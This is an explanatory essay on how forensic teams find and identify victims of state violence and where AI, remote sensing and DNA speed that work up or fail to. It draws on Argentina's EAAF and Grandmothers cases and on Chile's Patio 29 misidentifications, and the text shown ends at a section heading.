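# What AI, remote sensing and DNA can and cannot do in finding and identifying victims of state violence

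## How the missing are found and named, and what it means to speed this up

Enforced disappearance is the detention or abduction of a person by agents of a state, or by people acting with the state's consent, followed by a refusal to say what happened to that person. This slightly shortens the definition in the UN General Assembly's *International Convention for the Protection of All Persons from Enforced Disappearance* (2006). Because the state does not admit to holding the person, lawyers cannot visit them and courts cannot secure their release. Armed groups with no link to a government also abduct people, kill them and hide the bodies, and the convention obliges states to investigate those crimes. "Missing persons" is a broader term, which the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee applies to people whose families have no news of them, or whom reliable reports list as unaccounted for,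 because of an armed conflict.

Nobody knows how many people are missing worldwide. *Balancing risks and opportunities*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that the Red Cross and Red Crescent tracing network had more than 284,000 missing people on its register by the end of 2024, which the ICRC considers a fraction of the true number. Mexico alone had over 133,000 missing people and more than 72,000 unidentified bodies in October 2025, according to *IdentIA*, Frontier Tech Hub's outline of a pilot project for an AI search tool. *The search process*, by Salado Puerto, Abboud and colleagues (2021), describes the two sides of the problem as "identities without bodies" and "bodies without identity". A forensic search tries to match each name to a body.

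Researchers and companies now offer tools for many steps in finding and identifying the missing: language models to read documents; statistical models to rank regions; satellites, drones and radar to examine the ground; and DNA analysis to identify the bones. How much time each tool saves depends on how much of the total time its step takes.

### One search, from the report to the burial

Soldiers pull Andrés, a 21-year-old student, off a bus in December. Andrés and his story are invented, except for the details of his teeth, bones and clothes, which come from a worked example in the ICRC's *Forensic Identification of Human Remains* (2013), a short guide for non-experts.

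His mother reports him missing to the police, who decide whether to open a file. Under the UN Committee on Enforced Disappearances' *Guiding principles for the search for disappeared persons* (2019), they should have no choice. They should start searching at once, with no waiting period, "not even of hours", and presume that he is alive. They should therefore search barracks, prisons and hospitals before they search fields for a grave. The police also need to collect what people know of him in life, which forensic staff call antemortem data. Salado Puerto and colleagues would drop the word "antemortem" because it implies a death that nobody has established. He is 175 cm tall, has a gold crown on one of his upper front teeth, and fractured his left arm at the age of twelve. When the soldiers took him, he was wearing a gold watch, a shirt with blue and white stripes, and black trousers with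 gold-coloured buttons. The tool at this stage is a shared database that gives each missing person one file number. Without it, he can be recorded as two different people if two relatives spell his name differently.

Investigators, usually under a prosecutor, then look for arrest logs, morgue and cemetery registers, press reports and photographs, and talk to the other passengers, villagers and sometimes perpetrators. Whoever holds an archive decides what investigators may read. Archives can also be very large. Hannah Grigg of the Syria Justice and Accountability Center told an ICRC symposium in June 2025 that her organization holds over a million videos and well over a million government documents.

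*A Cloud-Native Architecture for Human-in-Control LLM-Assisted OpenSearch in Investigative Settings* (2026) describes a prototype in which a language model translates an investigator's plain question into a search engine's query language. Conventional queries tend to miss variant spellings, indirect references and the oddities of translated text. The developers tested the prototype on the emails of Enron, a bankrupt American energy company, because legal and ethical rules prevented them from using real case files. It is unknown how well it would work on carbon copies from a police station. Participants at the ICRC's symposium listed poorly validated models among the main risks of using AI in these searches.

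The ICRC's guide acknowledges that witness statements, such as a villager's memory of soldiers digging in a field in February, are often the best information about where a body lies. Where nobody talks, the head of the investigation can consult old aerial photographs, or a predictive model that ranks districts by how likely they are to hold clandestine graves (secret burials meant to hide a body). The choice of site matters because there are few digging crews.

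The field belongs to an army base. A judge has to sign a warrant and the army has to open the gate, and no tool is available for this step. The judge needs a file that makes the burial plausible. Forensic archaeologists can then survey the ground. They may use remote sensing, meaning observation from a satellite, aircraft or drone, and ground-penetrating radar, which sends radio pulses into the soil and records the echoes. These instruments detect disturbed soil, altered vegetation or buried objects, not bones, so an old drainage ditch can produce a false positive. The archaeologists decide which signals justify digging a trench.

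Excavation is deliberately slow because it destroys the site and so cannot be repeated, and because the position of each bone is evidence. The positions also show whether the team has found an original burial or a secondary grave, which holds remains moved from an earlier one. Remains are often moved by machine, so one skeleton may lie in several places. Digital mapping helps record the site, but trained people still do the digging with hand tools.

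In the mortuary, pathologists, anthropologists and dental experts establish whether the bones are human, whether they belong to the events under investigation, how many people they represent, who those people were and how they died. One skeleton belonged to a man aged 18 to 25 who was between 172 and 178 cm tall. Many missing young men fit that description, but far fewer also had a gold crown on the upper left central incisor, a healed break in the left upper arm and a striped shirt. Software can propose matches between the lists of missing people and of remains. Frontier Tech Hub began its pilot in Mexico in January 2026 to find out whether AI can do this faster than specialists working largely by hand.

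### What DNA adds

A laboratory takes a sample from a tooth or a long bone and extracts DNA. Most of the genome is the same in everyone, but people vary widely at certain points, typically in how many times a short stretch repeats. The laboratory reads perhaps twenty of these points. At each one, a person carries two variants, one from each parent. The list of these variants is the DNA profile.

To identify remains, the laboratory must compare their DNA profile with another. That could come from hair on Andrés's own comb or a baby tooth that his mother kept, but far more often it comes from a reference sample of a relative's blood or saliva. If the skeleton is Andrés's, it should share one variant with his mother at every point, apart from a rare mutation. A brother shares as much with Andrés on average as a parent does, but less predictably, because at any one point the brothers may share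 both variants, one or none. An aunt shares only about half as much. The laboratory may therefore need samples from several such relatives to reach the certainty that two parents would provide. It reports the strength of the match as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the remains belong to this family's missing relative than if they belong to an unrelated person.

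Relatives decide whether to give a sample, and they need to know what will happen to it. The convention forbids using genetic data collected in a search for any other purpose, except to prosecute the disappearance or obtain reparation. Tests can also reveal that a man is not the biological father of his child, and Salado Puerto and colleagues recommend that laboratories keep such findings from the family. The record must also show how the donor is related to each missing person. In an example from Salado Puerto and colleagues, one woman gives a single sample for a missing daughter and a missing sister, and the comparison will go wrong if the record omits either relationship.

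DNA cannot always settle an identification. If Andrés's brother had disappeared too, their mother's sample would fit both skeletons, and investigators would need the teeth, the old fracture or their ages to tell the two apart. When thousands of people are missing, some matches also occur by chance, and technicians make mistakes. The ICRC's guide therefore treats checking each DNA match against all the other data as critical in large programs.

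### The ruling and the return

The experts write a report of their findings, but a prosecutor, a judge or, in some countries, a special commission makes the legal identification. It takes effect when the death certificate is signed. Until then, Andrés is still legally missing, however good the match. Salado Puerto and colleagues allow three results: identification, exclusion or inconclusive. They advise against labels such as "probable", which leave a family with a doubt it can do nothing about.

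His mother decides how she wants to hear the news, who should be in the room and whether she wants to see the bones. If the identification is 99% probable, she may ask about the other 1%. She may also refuse to believe any of it. Salado Puerto and colleagues know of many accurate identifications that families rejected because they did not trust the institution that made them. According to the Argentine Forensic Anthropology Team (EAAF)'s *Forensic Guide to the Investigation, Recovery and Analysis of Human Skeletal Remains*, distrust of official experts was one reason independent forensic teams grew up in Latin America. EAAF was one of those teams, and it holds that relatives should be able to read the forensic reports, question the experts and bring in their own. An afternoon spent explaining the identification may be what finally closes the case, and it is hard to see how software would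 help with that.

### Why searches stall

The law is much stricter than the usual pace of these searches suggests. The convention requires states to search for disappeared people and, if they have died, to "locate, respect and return their remains". It also gives relatives a right to the truth. The committee's guiding principles specify adequate money and staff, unrestricted access to military sites and security archives, genetic databanks, and search bodies that do not answer to any institution that may have been involved. If the body is still missing, the authorities may suspend a search only when they have credible evidence of the person's fate and have exhausted every lead, recovery is physically impossible, and the family has consented.

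The duty has two weaknesses, though. The principles are guidance rather than treaty text, and the committee can deal only with disappearances that began after the convention came into force in 2010, or later for states that joined afterwards. The people forensic teams look for in Argentina, Chile, Guatemala and Bosnia disappeared before then, the most recent in the 1990s.

Some delays are technical, because the method does not exist yet or is too slow or unreliable for the number of cases. Before DNA analysis, even a competent laboratory might be unable to identify a skeleton with no dental records or old fractures. Better tools shorten these delays more or less directly.

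Other delays are physical. Perpetrators have burnt bodies, thrown them into the sea, or dug them up and scattered them, and some victims have no living relatives to give a reference sample. DNA testing can reunite the parts of one skeleton from several secondary graves, though this takes many more tests. It cannot identify bone so badly burnt that no DNA survives.

A delay is political, or a political bottleneck, if the wait would shorten with the same tools once someone with power over archives, access, money or prosecutions decided differently. Suppose a general keeps archaeologists and their radar out of a military base for five years. Better radar would not shorten that delay. If soldiers burnt Andrés's body instead, that was also a decision, but nobody can reverse it now, so the loss counts as physical.

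The test is hard to apply when the problem is money. If bones wait two years because the country has a single DNA laboratory, a larger budget would shorten the wait with the same tools. Read literally, the test would then make every shortage political, which seems too quick. Salado Puerto and colleagues point out that few countries have the economic and structural capacity to handle events with very large numbers of victims, and a government just out of a war may have nobody who could find the funds. The guiding principles make a search budget part of the state's duty, which is a reason to lean towards "political", but a state can have that duty and still lack the money.

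An unspent search budget would be evidence that someone in power chose not to search despite having the money or an offer of help. So would refusing foreign laboratories that were willing to do the work, or cutting the search team's funds while the rest of the justice system kept its own. Where no such evidence is on record, it is better to leave the cause open than to guess.

A political delay can also cause physical losses that opening the gate later cannot undo. During the general's five years, Andrés's mother may die without giving a DNA sample, the villager may forget which field the grave is in, and a contractor may build over it.

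### What one faster step is worth

Suppose one step takes up a share *p* of the total time of a search, and a new tool makes that step *s* times faster. The other steps still take 1 − *p*, and the improved one now takes *p*/*s*. The whole search becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the search for Andrés takes ten years, two of them spent reading documents (*p* = 0.2). A language model that reads a hundred times faster (*s* = 100) cuts those two years to about a week. The whole search still takes just over eight years, which makes it about 1.25 times faster. An infinitely fast reader would hardly do better, because the other eight years of work would remain.

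Now suppose the wait for official access takes up five of the ten years. If a minister halves that wait, the search takes seven and a half years even with no new tools, which makes it about 1.33 times faster. In this example, that is a larger gain than a hundredfold improvement in reading would bring.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and do not affect each other, which is only roughly true. A laboratory can process the family's samples while the judge is still considering the warrant, in which case faster processing may save no time. A good prediction of where the grave lies also saves time later because teams dig fewer trenches, while a model with many false positives makes them dig more. In some searches, the only clue is on one page among a million that no human team would ever have read. The tool then makes the search possible, which a ratio of two durations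 does not capture.

With thousands of cases the queue matters more than the length of any single search. If a laboratory can test 300 skeletons a year and the excavators, with better maps, start to deliver 600, the laboratory still tests 300 and the boxes pile up in its storeroom. (These numbers are again only an illustration.)

Working faster can also make identifications less accurate. Salado Puerto and colleagues write that the quality of a search, like the strength of a chain, depends on its weakest link. They list pressure for quick results among the causes of misidentification, along with basic errors such as a wrong label on a body bag. Because of one wrong label, Andrés's mother could receive a stranger's bones while her son stays unidentified in the mortuary, and two families would then have to begin again.

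## Argentina: case investigation, fingerprints and a genetic bank

The armed forces took power in Argentina in March 1976 and ruled until 1983. Soldiers and police abducted thousands of people they considered subversive, took them to secret detention centres and killed most of them. EAAF's *2006 Annual Report* puts the number of disappearances reported by 2003 at 9,225. Human rights organizations use the figure of 30,000, which *Cuántos son los desaparecidos y cuántas las víctimas de la desaparición forzada* describes as the canonical figure in a recurrent dispute. The percentage of victims found therefore depends on which total is used.

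### Snow and his students

Relatives began finding graves before the regime fell. *Nombrar a los desaparecidos* (Catoggio, 2021) reports that in October 1982 hundreds of unidentified burials were found in the cemetery of Grand Bourg, near the Campo de Mayo army base outside Buenos Aires. Cemetery registers listed such dead as "N.N.", meaning no name. Judges ordered exhumations and gravediggers carried them out, because nobody yet thought the work called for archaeologists.

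In the talk *El trabajo del EAAF*, Somigliana (2014), a member of the team since 1987, describes what happened to the bones from Grand Bourg. They went in bags to a court office in La Plata, where nobody could identify them, and in 1987 a judge sent them to a common ossuary. Investigators can now work out from documents who many of those people were, but they cannot recover their bones.

In May 1984 a delegation of American scientists arrived at the request of CONADEP, the new government's commission on the disappeared. One member, Clyde Snow, was an anthropologist who had identified plane crash victims from their skeletons. He stayed on for one more exhumation, in the cemetery of Boulogne, and took a group of students with him. The skeleton belonged to a younger woman than the one the court was looking for, and its forehead had a hole of the kind that a 9 mm pistol makes at close range.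 Snow's testimony at the trial of the junta leaders in 1985 helped refute the army's claim that the unidentified (N.N.) dead had been killed in shoot-outs.

The students went on to form EAAF, and Snow later trained others in Chile. According to Catoggio, the government's human rights office refused to give the students money or CONADEP's files, which they needed for information about the victims when they were alive. Two laws of 1986 and 1987 then halted most prosecutions.

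Somigliana describes how this affected one group of bodies. In August 1976, captors took thirty prisoners from a police building in Buenos Aires to Fátima, shot them and set off a bomb. Fingerprints identified five of them, and the army exhumed the rest in 1984 at a judge's request. In 1987 the case passed to the military courts. A judge had a small room built in the cemetery at Derqui, put twenty-five wooden urns in it, padlocked the door and filed the key with the case papers. The urns stayed there until courts began to reopen such cases in 1997 and 1998. No laboratory could have done much with the bones in the first years, but the obstacle to identifying them was also political.

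### Why the state kept records of the people it had killed

The killers disposed of most victims either by throwing them from aircraft into the sea or the River Plate, or by shooting them and leaving their bodies in the street or on waste ground. Secret burial was less common and happened mainly in provinces such as Córdoba and Tucumán. Somigliana's explanation is that death flights could not leave from there, and that corpses on street corners would have attracted too much notice in smaller cities.

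When an "anonymous" phone call reported a body in the street, the police routinely wrote a description, took photographs and fingerprints, and had a doctor examine the corpse. The civil registry issued a death certificate and a burial permit, and the cemetery recorded the body as N.N. in its book. EAAF therefore distinguishes between the clandestine state, which killed, and the bureaucratic state, which continued its usual paperwork. Somigliana thinks the clerks often did not know which deaths to leave out of the records because the line between legal and illegal had become so blurred.

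Snow saw that these forms could reveal the killings even before any victim was identified. With María Julia Bihurriet, an official who helped him despite her superiors' lack of interest, he compared burial records from 110 municipalities in Buenos Aires province. In 34 of them, the number of N.N. burials during the dictatorship differed significantly from the usual number. Before the dictatorship, an N.N. was typically a man over fifty who had died alone of natural causes, but now they were young men and women who had been killed violently, often in groups.

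Linking a certificate to a skeleton was harder. In principle, the certificate leads to a burial permit, and the permit to a plot. But at the municipal cemetery of Avellaneda, the register listed about 210 burials and EAAF dug up about 350 skeletons, with no way of telling which entry belonged to which bones.

The team therefore also reconstructed how the repression had been carried out. Its members interviewed relatives, survivors of the detention centres and former militants to learn who had belonged to which group, who had disappeared in the same week and where the captors had taken them. The security forces targeted organizations, so people who knew each other tended to disappear together and end up in the same centre. If several bodies matching such a group in age and sex turned up on the same day, EAAF could test whether they were those people.

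Fingerprints were the best test available. Argentina fingerprints every citizen at least twice, for two compulsory identity documents, and the police had kept many of the N.N. prints on microfilm. EAAF gained access to the civil registry in La Plata in 1997 and to the police archives in 1998. The team picked an N.N. whose date and place of death fitted a missing person, then compared the N.N.'s prints with the print on that person's identity file. If the two seemed to match, official fingerprint experts checked them and a federal court authorized the identification. Nobody looked for the grave until then, and the families did not have to be disturbed until there was something definite to tell them.

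Getting the identity files took years, mostly for practical reasons. EAAF had 6,053 by the end of 2001, but then the economy collapsed and the state agencies ran short of paper and toner. The registry let a team member photograph the files with a digital camera instead, which was much quicker, and by 2005 the collection covered 7,200 of the 9,225 people on the list.

Many of the police prints were smudged or faint. Emilce Moler, a mathematician at the University of Mar del Plata, developed ways to sharpen the images with software so that an expert could compare them. People still chose the candidates and judged the matches. EAAF credits this early use of computing in Argentine casework with helping to identify "a number of" people, but gives no figure.

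A match can establish that a person is dead even when the body can no longer be recovered. Cemeteries may legally clear a grave after five or ten years if nobody pays the fee, and nobody pays it for a body buried as N.N. (unidentified). The bones then go into a general ossuary with thousands of others, so evidence was lost without anyone having to order its destruction.

### Blood from thousands of relatives

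EAAF obtained its first DNA identifications in 1991, when the American geneticist Mary-Claire King and her Chilean colleague Cristián Orrego made three for the team. For years afterwards, the team depended on laboratories abroad that did the work as a favour, so its cases had to wait their turn. The team also needed a hypothesis about whose remains it had before each test, because the laboratory compared one skeleton with one family and reported only whether they matched. In 2001 the team identified two disappeared Argentines and ten Uruguayans, according to EAAF's *Informe Anual 2001* (2001).

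Traditional detective work remained useful alongside DNA testing. In December 1977 a navy task force abducted a group connected with the Santa Cruz church in Buenos Aires, including Azucena Villaflor, a founder of the Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo. Later that month bodies washed up on beaches to the south. Fingerprints identified one as Ángela Auad, who had disappeared with the group. EAAF then knew which families' DNA to compare with that of the other five bodies, and the tests identified all five.

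In 2007 EAAF launched a campaign to collect blood from relatives all over the country. The US Congress provided money, and the Argentine state provided hospitals and staff. With these samples and its own genetics laboratory, EAAF could now compare every skeleton with every family, without first having to guess whose it was. The team divides each relative's blood into three samples, keeping two and giving one to the state. Human rights groups had asked for this because they did not want governments alone to hold the blood.

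Somigliana estimated in October 2012 that the team had made about 200 identifications before 2008 and 370 to 380 since. IPS reported a total of 515 around that time, so his second figure may be somewhat high. By either count, identifications rose from about eight a year to more than sixty. For many of the skeletons identified since 2008, the documents had contained no clue to who they were.

By March 2025, EAAF had located 1,647 sets of remains or records of killings and had found and identified the remains of 838 people, according to EAAF's *El Equipo Argentino de Antropología Forense*. The identity of 809 was still unknown. After 2012, the pace of identifications had fallen to between twenty and thirty a year. Some of the remaining bones contain too little DNA, and some victims have no living relatives, but a large part of the problem is that the right relative has never given blood. In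 2012, fewer than half the families had given samples.

Some relatives do not know that they can give a blood sample. EAAF recovered the body of Daniel Esquivel, a Paraguayan priest, from a mass grave in 2005 and suspected who he was, but took nine years to find his twin sister. Other families refuse. The wing of the Mothers led by Hebe de Bonafini demanded that the disappeared come back alive, and saw accepting a skeleton as giving up the demand for justice. Somigliana also describes a more private hesitation, in which a person about to have a finger pricked may wonder what will happen if the test finds a match.

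DNA identification is quick when relatives' blood samples are already in the bank. In June 2012, three bodies were found in an oil drum in San Fernando. All three families had given samples, and EAAF identified the bodies within about six weeks.

### La Perla

La Perla was a detention centre of the Third Army Corps outside the city of Córdoba. More than 2,000 people disappeared there, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Forensic anthropologists identify 17 dictatorship victims in Córdoba military field*. The surrounding garrison covers 14,000 hectares.

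Investigators knew roughly where to look from the start. In March 1984 a farm labourer, José Julián Solanille, led CONADEP to a rise called Loma del Torito, and Shore's *Fotografía de reconocimiento de Lomas del Torito* (1984) records the digging that followed. But witnesses said the army had emptied the graves. In a motion titled *Proyecto de Resolución* (2026), Estévez, Castagneto and other opposition members of Congress say the army did this with heavy machinery in 1979, when the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights visited the country.

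EAAF began systematic searches of the garrison in 2004, at the request of a federal court. The breakthrough came from an aerial photograph taken in July 1979. Geologist Guillermo Sagripanti searched it for ground disturbed by people and found marked changes just south of the hill. The team checked these against the testimony in the court file. EAAF's *Hallazgo de restos óseos en el Ex Centro Clandestino de Detención* reports that the photograph and testimony together reduced the search area to about ten hectares. Excavation began in September 2025, and the first bones appeared within five days.

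EAAF's *Búsqueda de personas desaparecidas en el ex centro clandestino La Perla* reports that between September and November the team dug about 470 trenches, totalling some 10,000 metres, across four hectares. At that rate, covering the whole garrison would have taken 3,500 seasons. A second stage, from May to October 2026, covered roughly three more hectares.

The trenches contained no complete skeletons. The bones lay scattered in the soil used to refill the pits, and are probably what the machines left behind when the army took the bodies elsewhere. Identification therefore depended on getting DNA from single bones. EAAF identified twelve people in March 2026 and seventeen in May. By 4 December the total had reached 49, from 146 bone samples, according to El Litoral's *Identificaron los restos de once desaparecidos en el centro clandestino La Perla* (2026). The last eleven included René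 Salamanca, a leader of the Córdoba car workers, who was taken from his home in the early hours of the day of the coup. Another ten DNA profiles remain unidentified because no suitable relative has given blood.

A single bone also offers little other evidence when DNA cannot settle an identification. EAAF's *12 identificados y nuevos trabajos de búsqueda en La Perla, Cordoba* explains that the laboratory could not tell whether one bone came from Adriana or Cecilia Carranza, who were twins. At the Pozo de Vargas, a well in Tucumán that held 149 victims, the team had the same difficulty with three brothers who had left no children.

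Forty-one years passed between Solanille's hill and the first of these finds, for several overlapping reasons. The amnesty laws account for much of the first twenty years. The removal of the bodies explains why later teams could dig close by and miss what remained. Nobody in 1984 could have identified a person from an isolated bone. The photograph existed all along, but EAAF's account does not establish where it was kept. If it was in an archive that investigators could not consult, that part of the delay was political.

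EAAF has already searched most of the cemeteries and the places that direct witnesses could point out, so it now also uses two newer tools, ground-penetrating radar and lidar, a laser scanner that maps the shape of the ground from an aircraft. The first lidar flight covered nearly 5,000 hectares at Campo de Mayo. University specialists need several months to process the data from such flights. Mariella Fumagalli, who coordinates the searches, warns in EAAF's *Nueva tecnología del Equipo Argentino de Antropología Forense para la búsqueda* that the tools are not magic and make no sense without testimony to interpret them.

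### The stolen grandchildren

The thirtieth person named at La Perla was Alejandro Jerez Bodereau. The Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo (Abuelas de Plaza de Mayo, 2026) are still looking for his son or daughter, who was born in captivity. The military let some pregnant prisoners give birth before killing them, and gave the babies to other families under false names. In this case the missing person is alive and may not know that anyone is searching.

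An ordinary paternity test was no use because the parents had disappeared. In the early 1980s the Grandmothers asked geneticists whether their own blood could be tested instead. King helped develop the method, which became known as the grandparentage index.

Consider one point in the genome, where the child carries two variants, A and B. The father's parents have four variants between them, and each has a one in four chance of being the one that reached the child. The same holds for the mother's parents. Suppose that A occurs once among the four on the father's side, B occurs once on the mother's side, and neither occurs on the other side. A true grandchild of these two couples then has A and B with probability 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. If each variant makes up 5% of those in the population, an unrelated child has the pair with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1/200. The likelihood ratio is

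(1/16) / (1/200) = 12.5

Three independent points like this give a combined ratio of 12.5 × 12.5 × 12.5, or about 1,950. If other evidence had already put the chance of the relationship at 50%, it is now 1,950/1,951, or about 99.95%. The frequencies used here are invented for the example. If neither of the child's variants at a point occurs among the father's parents, the child is not their grandchild, barring a mutation. Someone who has only a doubt about their identity has to be compared with hundreds of families, so a ratio of 1,950 would be too weak and the laboratory would need to test more points.

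In 1984 laboratories could not yet read the genome in this way, so they relied mainly on HLA types, markers on white blood cells that differ greatly from person to person. King later added mitochondrial DNA. A mother passes it to all her children almost unchanged, so a sample from the maternal grandmother can be enough to test a child's link to the mother's side of the family.

The grandmothers were growing old, and in 1987 Congress created the National Genetic Data Bank to keep the families' genetic data for as long as the search might last. It is separate from EAAF's bank, which is used to identify the dead. Global Voices' *Argentina's Grandmothers of Plaza de Mayo find 129th child who went missing* (2019) reported the 129th case that April. By June 2026 the Grandmothers had found 140 of the missing children and were looking for nearly 300 more.

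That is eleven people in seven years, and a faster laboratory would hardly have changed the number, because someone first has to suspect the truth. Guillermo Pérez Roisinblit, one of the grandchildren, says his case was solved because someone rang the Grandmothers' office with the missing information. Without such a call, a person with doubts has to come forward or an investigator has to notice a false birth certificate.

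Artificial intelligence entered this search in 2023, when Santiago Barros, an Argentine advertising professional, fed photographs of disappeared couples into the image generator Midjourney to show what their children might look like as adults. He published the portraits on an Instagram account called IAbuelas. Such a portrait may prompt someone to ask questions, but it cannot identify anyone, because two parents can have children with very different faces and the generator has no information about which genetic variants a particular child inherited. Someone who looks nothing like the portrait could still be the couple's child, so it cannot rule out a family the way a blood test can.

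### The sea and the silence

Somigliana estimates that about half of the disappeared probably died on the flights, and that 1 or 2 percent of their bodies washed ashore. Smithsonian Magazine counts at least 65 bodies that washed ashore in Argentina and Uruguay. The two figures roughly agree if the total is the 9,000 or so reported cases. If the true total is 30,000, the share recovered is even smaller. EAAF has identified some of the victims whom the authorities buried on the coast. Those whose bodies never washed ashore have no graves to find, and Somigliana says most of the disappeared will never be identified.

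These families could still learn what happened from documents. The detention centres kept their own records, because the officers in charge decided who would die and needed to know whom they were holding. Somigliana says these records are the hardest to get, and that fewer of them have surfaced than of any other kind.

The perpetrators have mostly kept quiet. The courts have convicted more than 1,200 people, but Somigliana points out that anyone who admits to taking part goes to prison and can expect no reduction in sentence for helping. It is hard to know whether offering lighter sentences would have produced useful information, and many families would have found such an offer unacceptable. Silence does not necessarily prevent parole. Eduardo Ruffo, serving a life sentence for crimes at the Automotores Orletti centre, obtained parole in 2026 without having revealed what became of his victims,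 according to Abuelas de Plaza de Mayo (2026).

### Policy since 2024

After Javier Milei became president in December 2023, his government began to dismantle parts of the state's search. In March 2024 the defence ministry dismissed most of a civilian team that had been searching the armed forces' archives for evidence since 2010. The ministry said the team had taken on work that belonged to the courts and used it to persecute the military. In August Milei dissolved the special investigation unit of the state commission that looks for the stolen children. The government argued that criminal investigation is a matter for prosecutors and judges, and that a unit of the executive with such powers violates the constitution.

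The Grandmothers and other critics reply that the state committed these crimes and has a duty to search its own files. The unit could request official records without waiting for a judge, which mattered when the only lead was a doubtful birth certificate. The constitutional argument may be correct, but the search could still slow down unless the prosecutors received the staff and access that the unit lost. Only one or two grandchildren are found each year, so a bad year may be chance, and the count cannot show whether the search has slowed.

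In May 2025 a decree took away the genetic bank's autonomy and placed it under the science secretariat, as part of a drive to shrink the administration and save money. Congress rejected the decree in August.

The argument then moved to the bank's budget. In 2026 prosecutors went to court, with the Grandmothers' support, because lack of money had brought the bank close to a standstill. Federal judge Alejo Ramos Padilla warned that losing stored samples for lack of funds would cause irreversible damage. He issued an interim order, and the government restored the money. Because the same laboratory could work again once the state paid for it, this is a much clearer political bottleneck than the closure of the investigation unit.

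EAAF is an independent organization but relies partly on public funds. Estévez and colleagues accuse parts of the government of cutting off money to human rights bodies to stop them finding evidence. That is an opposition party's account of the motive, and the government says it aims to save money. The excavation at La Perla has still gone ahead, on army land and under a federal judge's orders, with help from the province, the city and two universities. The court case also stopped a government plan to pave a road through the reserve, which might have destroyed or covered part of the site.

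## Patio 29 in Chile: how bodies were given the wrong names

Between 1993 and 2002, Chile's state forensic service, the Servicio Médico Legal (SML), assigned names to 96 skeletons from one plot of Santiago's General Cemetery and gave the remains to families for burial. Later analysis showed that 59 of the names were wrong. In all but the last case, the examiners had worked without DNA, comparing bones, teeth and photographs with what relatives remembered.

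### The plot and its paperwork

After General Augusto Pinochet's coup of 11 September 1973, soldiers and police left bodies in the streets of Santiago, beside the Mapocho river and in the San Carlos canal. Morgue and cemetery staff collected them at night, and the cemetery buried many as N.N. in a section called Patio 29. The Cámara de Diputados' *Informe de la Comisión de Derechos Humanos, Nacionalidad y Ciudadanía*, the record of a 2006 congressional inquiry, describes records much like Argentina's but less reliable. The men who collected the bodies often wrote down the last stop on their round instead of where they had found each body. Most bodies arrived naked, and gravediggers shared out the clothes among the coffins, so a shirt found with a skeleton could have belonged to someone else.

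The civil registry held the fingerprints of almost every Chilean, but the morgue took none from many of the dead. The Condor Years, a website on South America's dictatorships, describes fingerprint cards for hands that were burned, decayed or "amputated by gunshot". Fingerprint comparison, the test that worked best in Argentina, was therefore often impossible.

In 1979 the Catholic Church's human rights office reported the burials, and a judge forbade anyone to move the bodies. The case passed to a military court in 1980 and made no progress for ten years. At least twice, workers moved a large but unknown number of bodies from the plot, once to a common grave and once to the crematorium.

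The excavation took place in September 1991, after the return to democracy. The court appointed Isabel Reveco and Iván Cáceres of the Grupo de Antropología Forense (GAF), an independent team that Clyde Snow had trained. According to Undark's *Grave Mistakes*, they opened 106 graves (107 in the congressional record) and recovered 125 sets of remains. A later dig recovered one more set. Of the 126 people, 121 had been shot, and 70 skulls were badly shattered.

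There had already been a sign that the registers were unreliable. In January 1991, investigators opened a grave that should have held a 16-year-old boy and found the remains of two men, aged about 40 and 50.

### Two teams fall out

The GAF and the SML examined the skeletons separately, in the same building. The GAF distrusted the SML, which still employed many people from the Pinochet years. Both teams' work contributed to the first 23 identifications, in 1993.

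That was too slow for Pamela Pereira, the lawyer in the case, whose father was among the disappeared. Early that year, when the judge refused to release a group of bodies, she complained to the appeals court, which ordered him to hand them over. The main association of relatives later told the inquiry that it had never asked for this and would have preferred slower, better work.

Reveco and Cáceres disagreed about whether the GAF should take on ordinary criminal cases, and Reveco left in March 1994. She then joined the SML's new identification unit at the urging of families, who wanted someone they trusted there. The SML identified 50 bodies that year and 19 the next. It had begun to use superimposition, laying a photograph of a missing person's face over an image of a skull to see whether the features line up.

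Flor Lazo's family was one of those Reveco telephoned in late 1994. Soldiers had taken Lazo's father and two brothers from their home in Paine, a farming area south of Santiago, in October 1973. Patricia Hernández, the head of the unit, told Lazo that the unit had found her brother Rodolfo, and that his killers had shot him more than two dozen times and thrown him into the San Carlos canal. Lazo saw the skeleton laid out. "I believed in science," she told Undark. The family held an all-night wake and buried the bones in Paine. Only her mother refused to accept that they were Rodolfo's.

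### The first warning

In August 1994, a few months before that telephone call, Cáceres and a colleague, Kenneth Jensen, compared the unit's new matches with the records and questioned 13 of them. In one case the man's age and the skeleton's differed by up to ten years. Another man had lost some of his molars, but the skeleton matched to him had them all. Cáceres and Jensen asked the court to add genetic tests. The SML's director replied that their information was incomplete, Reveco saw the criticism as revenge, and the judge did not seek another opinion.

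Years later, DNA tests excluded five of the 13 identifications (38%), left one undecided and were compatible with the other seven. The same round of tests excluded 54% of all the identifications it covered. The numbers are small, but the cases with visible contradictions seem to have been no worse than the rest. The relatives' information was evidently so poor that examiners could learn little from whether a body matched it.

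### The Glasgow results

In November 1994 Hernández flew to Scotland with 21 plaster casts of skulls, bone from 20 skeletons, and blood and hair from 19 families. Peter Vanezis, a forensic pathologist at the University of Glasgow, had agreed to help. His department used the material in two ways, and the results contradicted each other.

América González, an SML doctor who was studying there, superimposed photographs on the casts. In October 1995 she reported 16 definite identifications and wrote that science guaranteed there were no errors. Reviewers from the University of Granada later calculated that 70% of the identities had changed since the preliminary list she had sent in July. A specialist in China had rechecked the work with the same technique, and Vanezis cited his agreement as confirmation.

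The other test compared mitochondrial DNA from the bones with that of relatives on the mother's side. Vanezis at first reported no match between any bone and any relative. The full results, in July 1996, included a few matches, but the profiles were so common that these could be due to chance. He had initially thought that the bones and the casts came from different bodies. The SML's laboratory later retested six of the skeletons and obtained the same DNA sequences. In three cases it also found that a long bone and the skull or teeth belonged to the same person. The simpler explanation for the lack of reliable matches was that the skeletons had been given the wrong names.

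The SML gave the Glasgow findings to the examiners whose work was in question, and they dismissed the findings. Two of the service's geneticists had told the director in August 1996 that 13 of the 20 bones matched none of the families, and that this was conclusive. The judge received no official copy until 2002, when the Supreme Court's prosecutor demanded one. She found carelessness but no intention to hide evidence, but Pereira called it concealment. The SML made only four more identifications after 1995, so the silence probably caused few new errors. It mainly left families mourning at the wrong graves for another ten years.

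### Counting the errors

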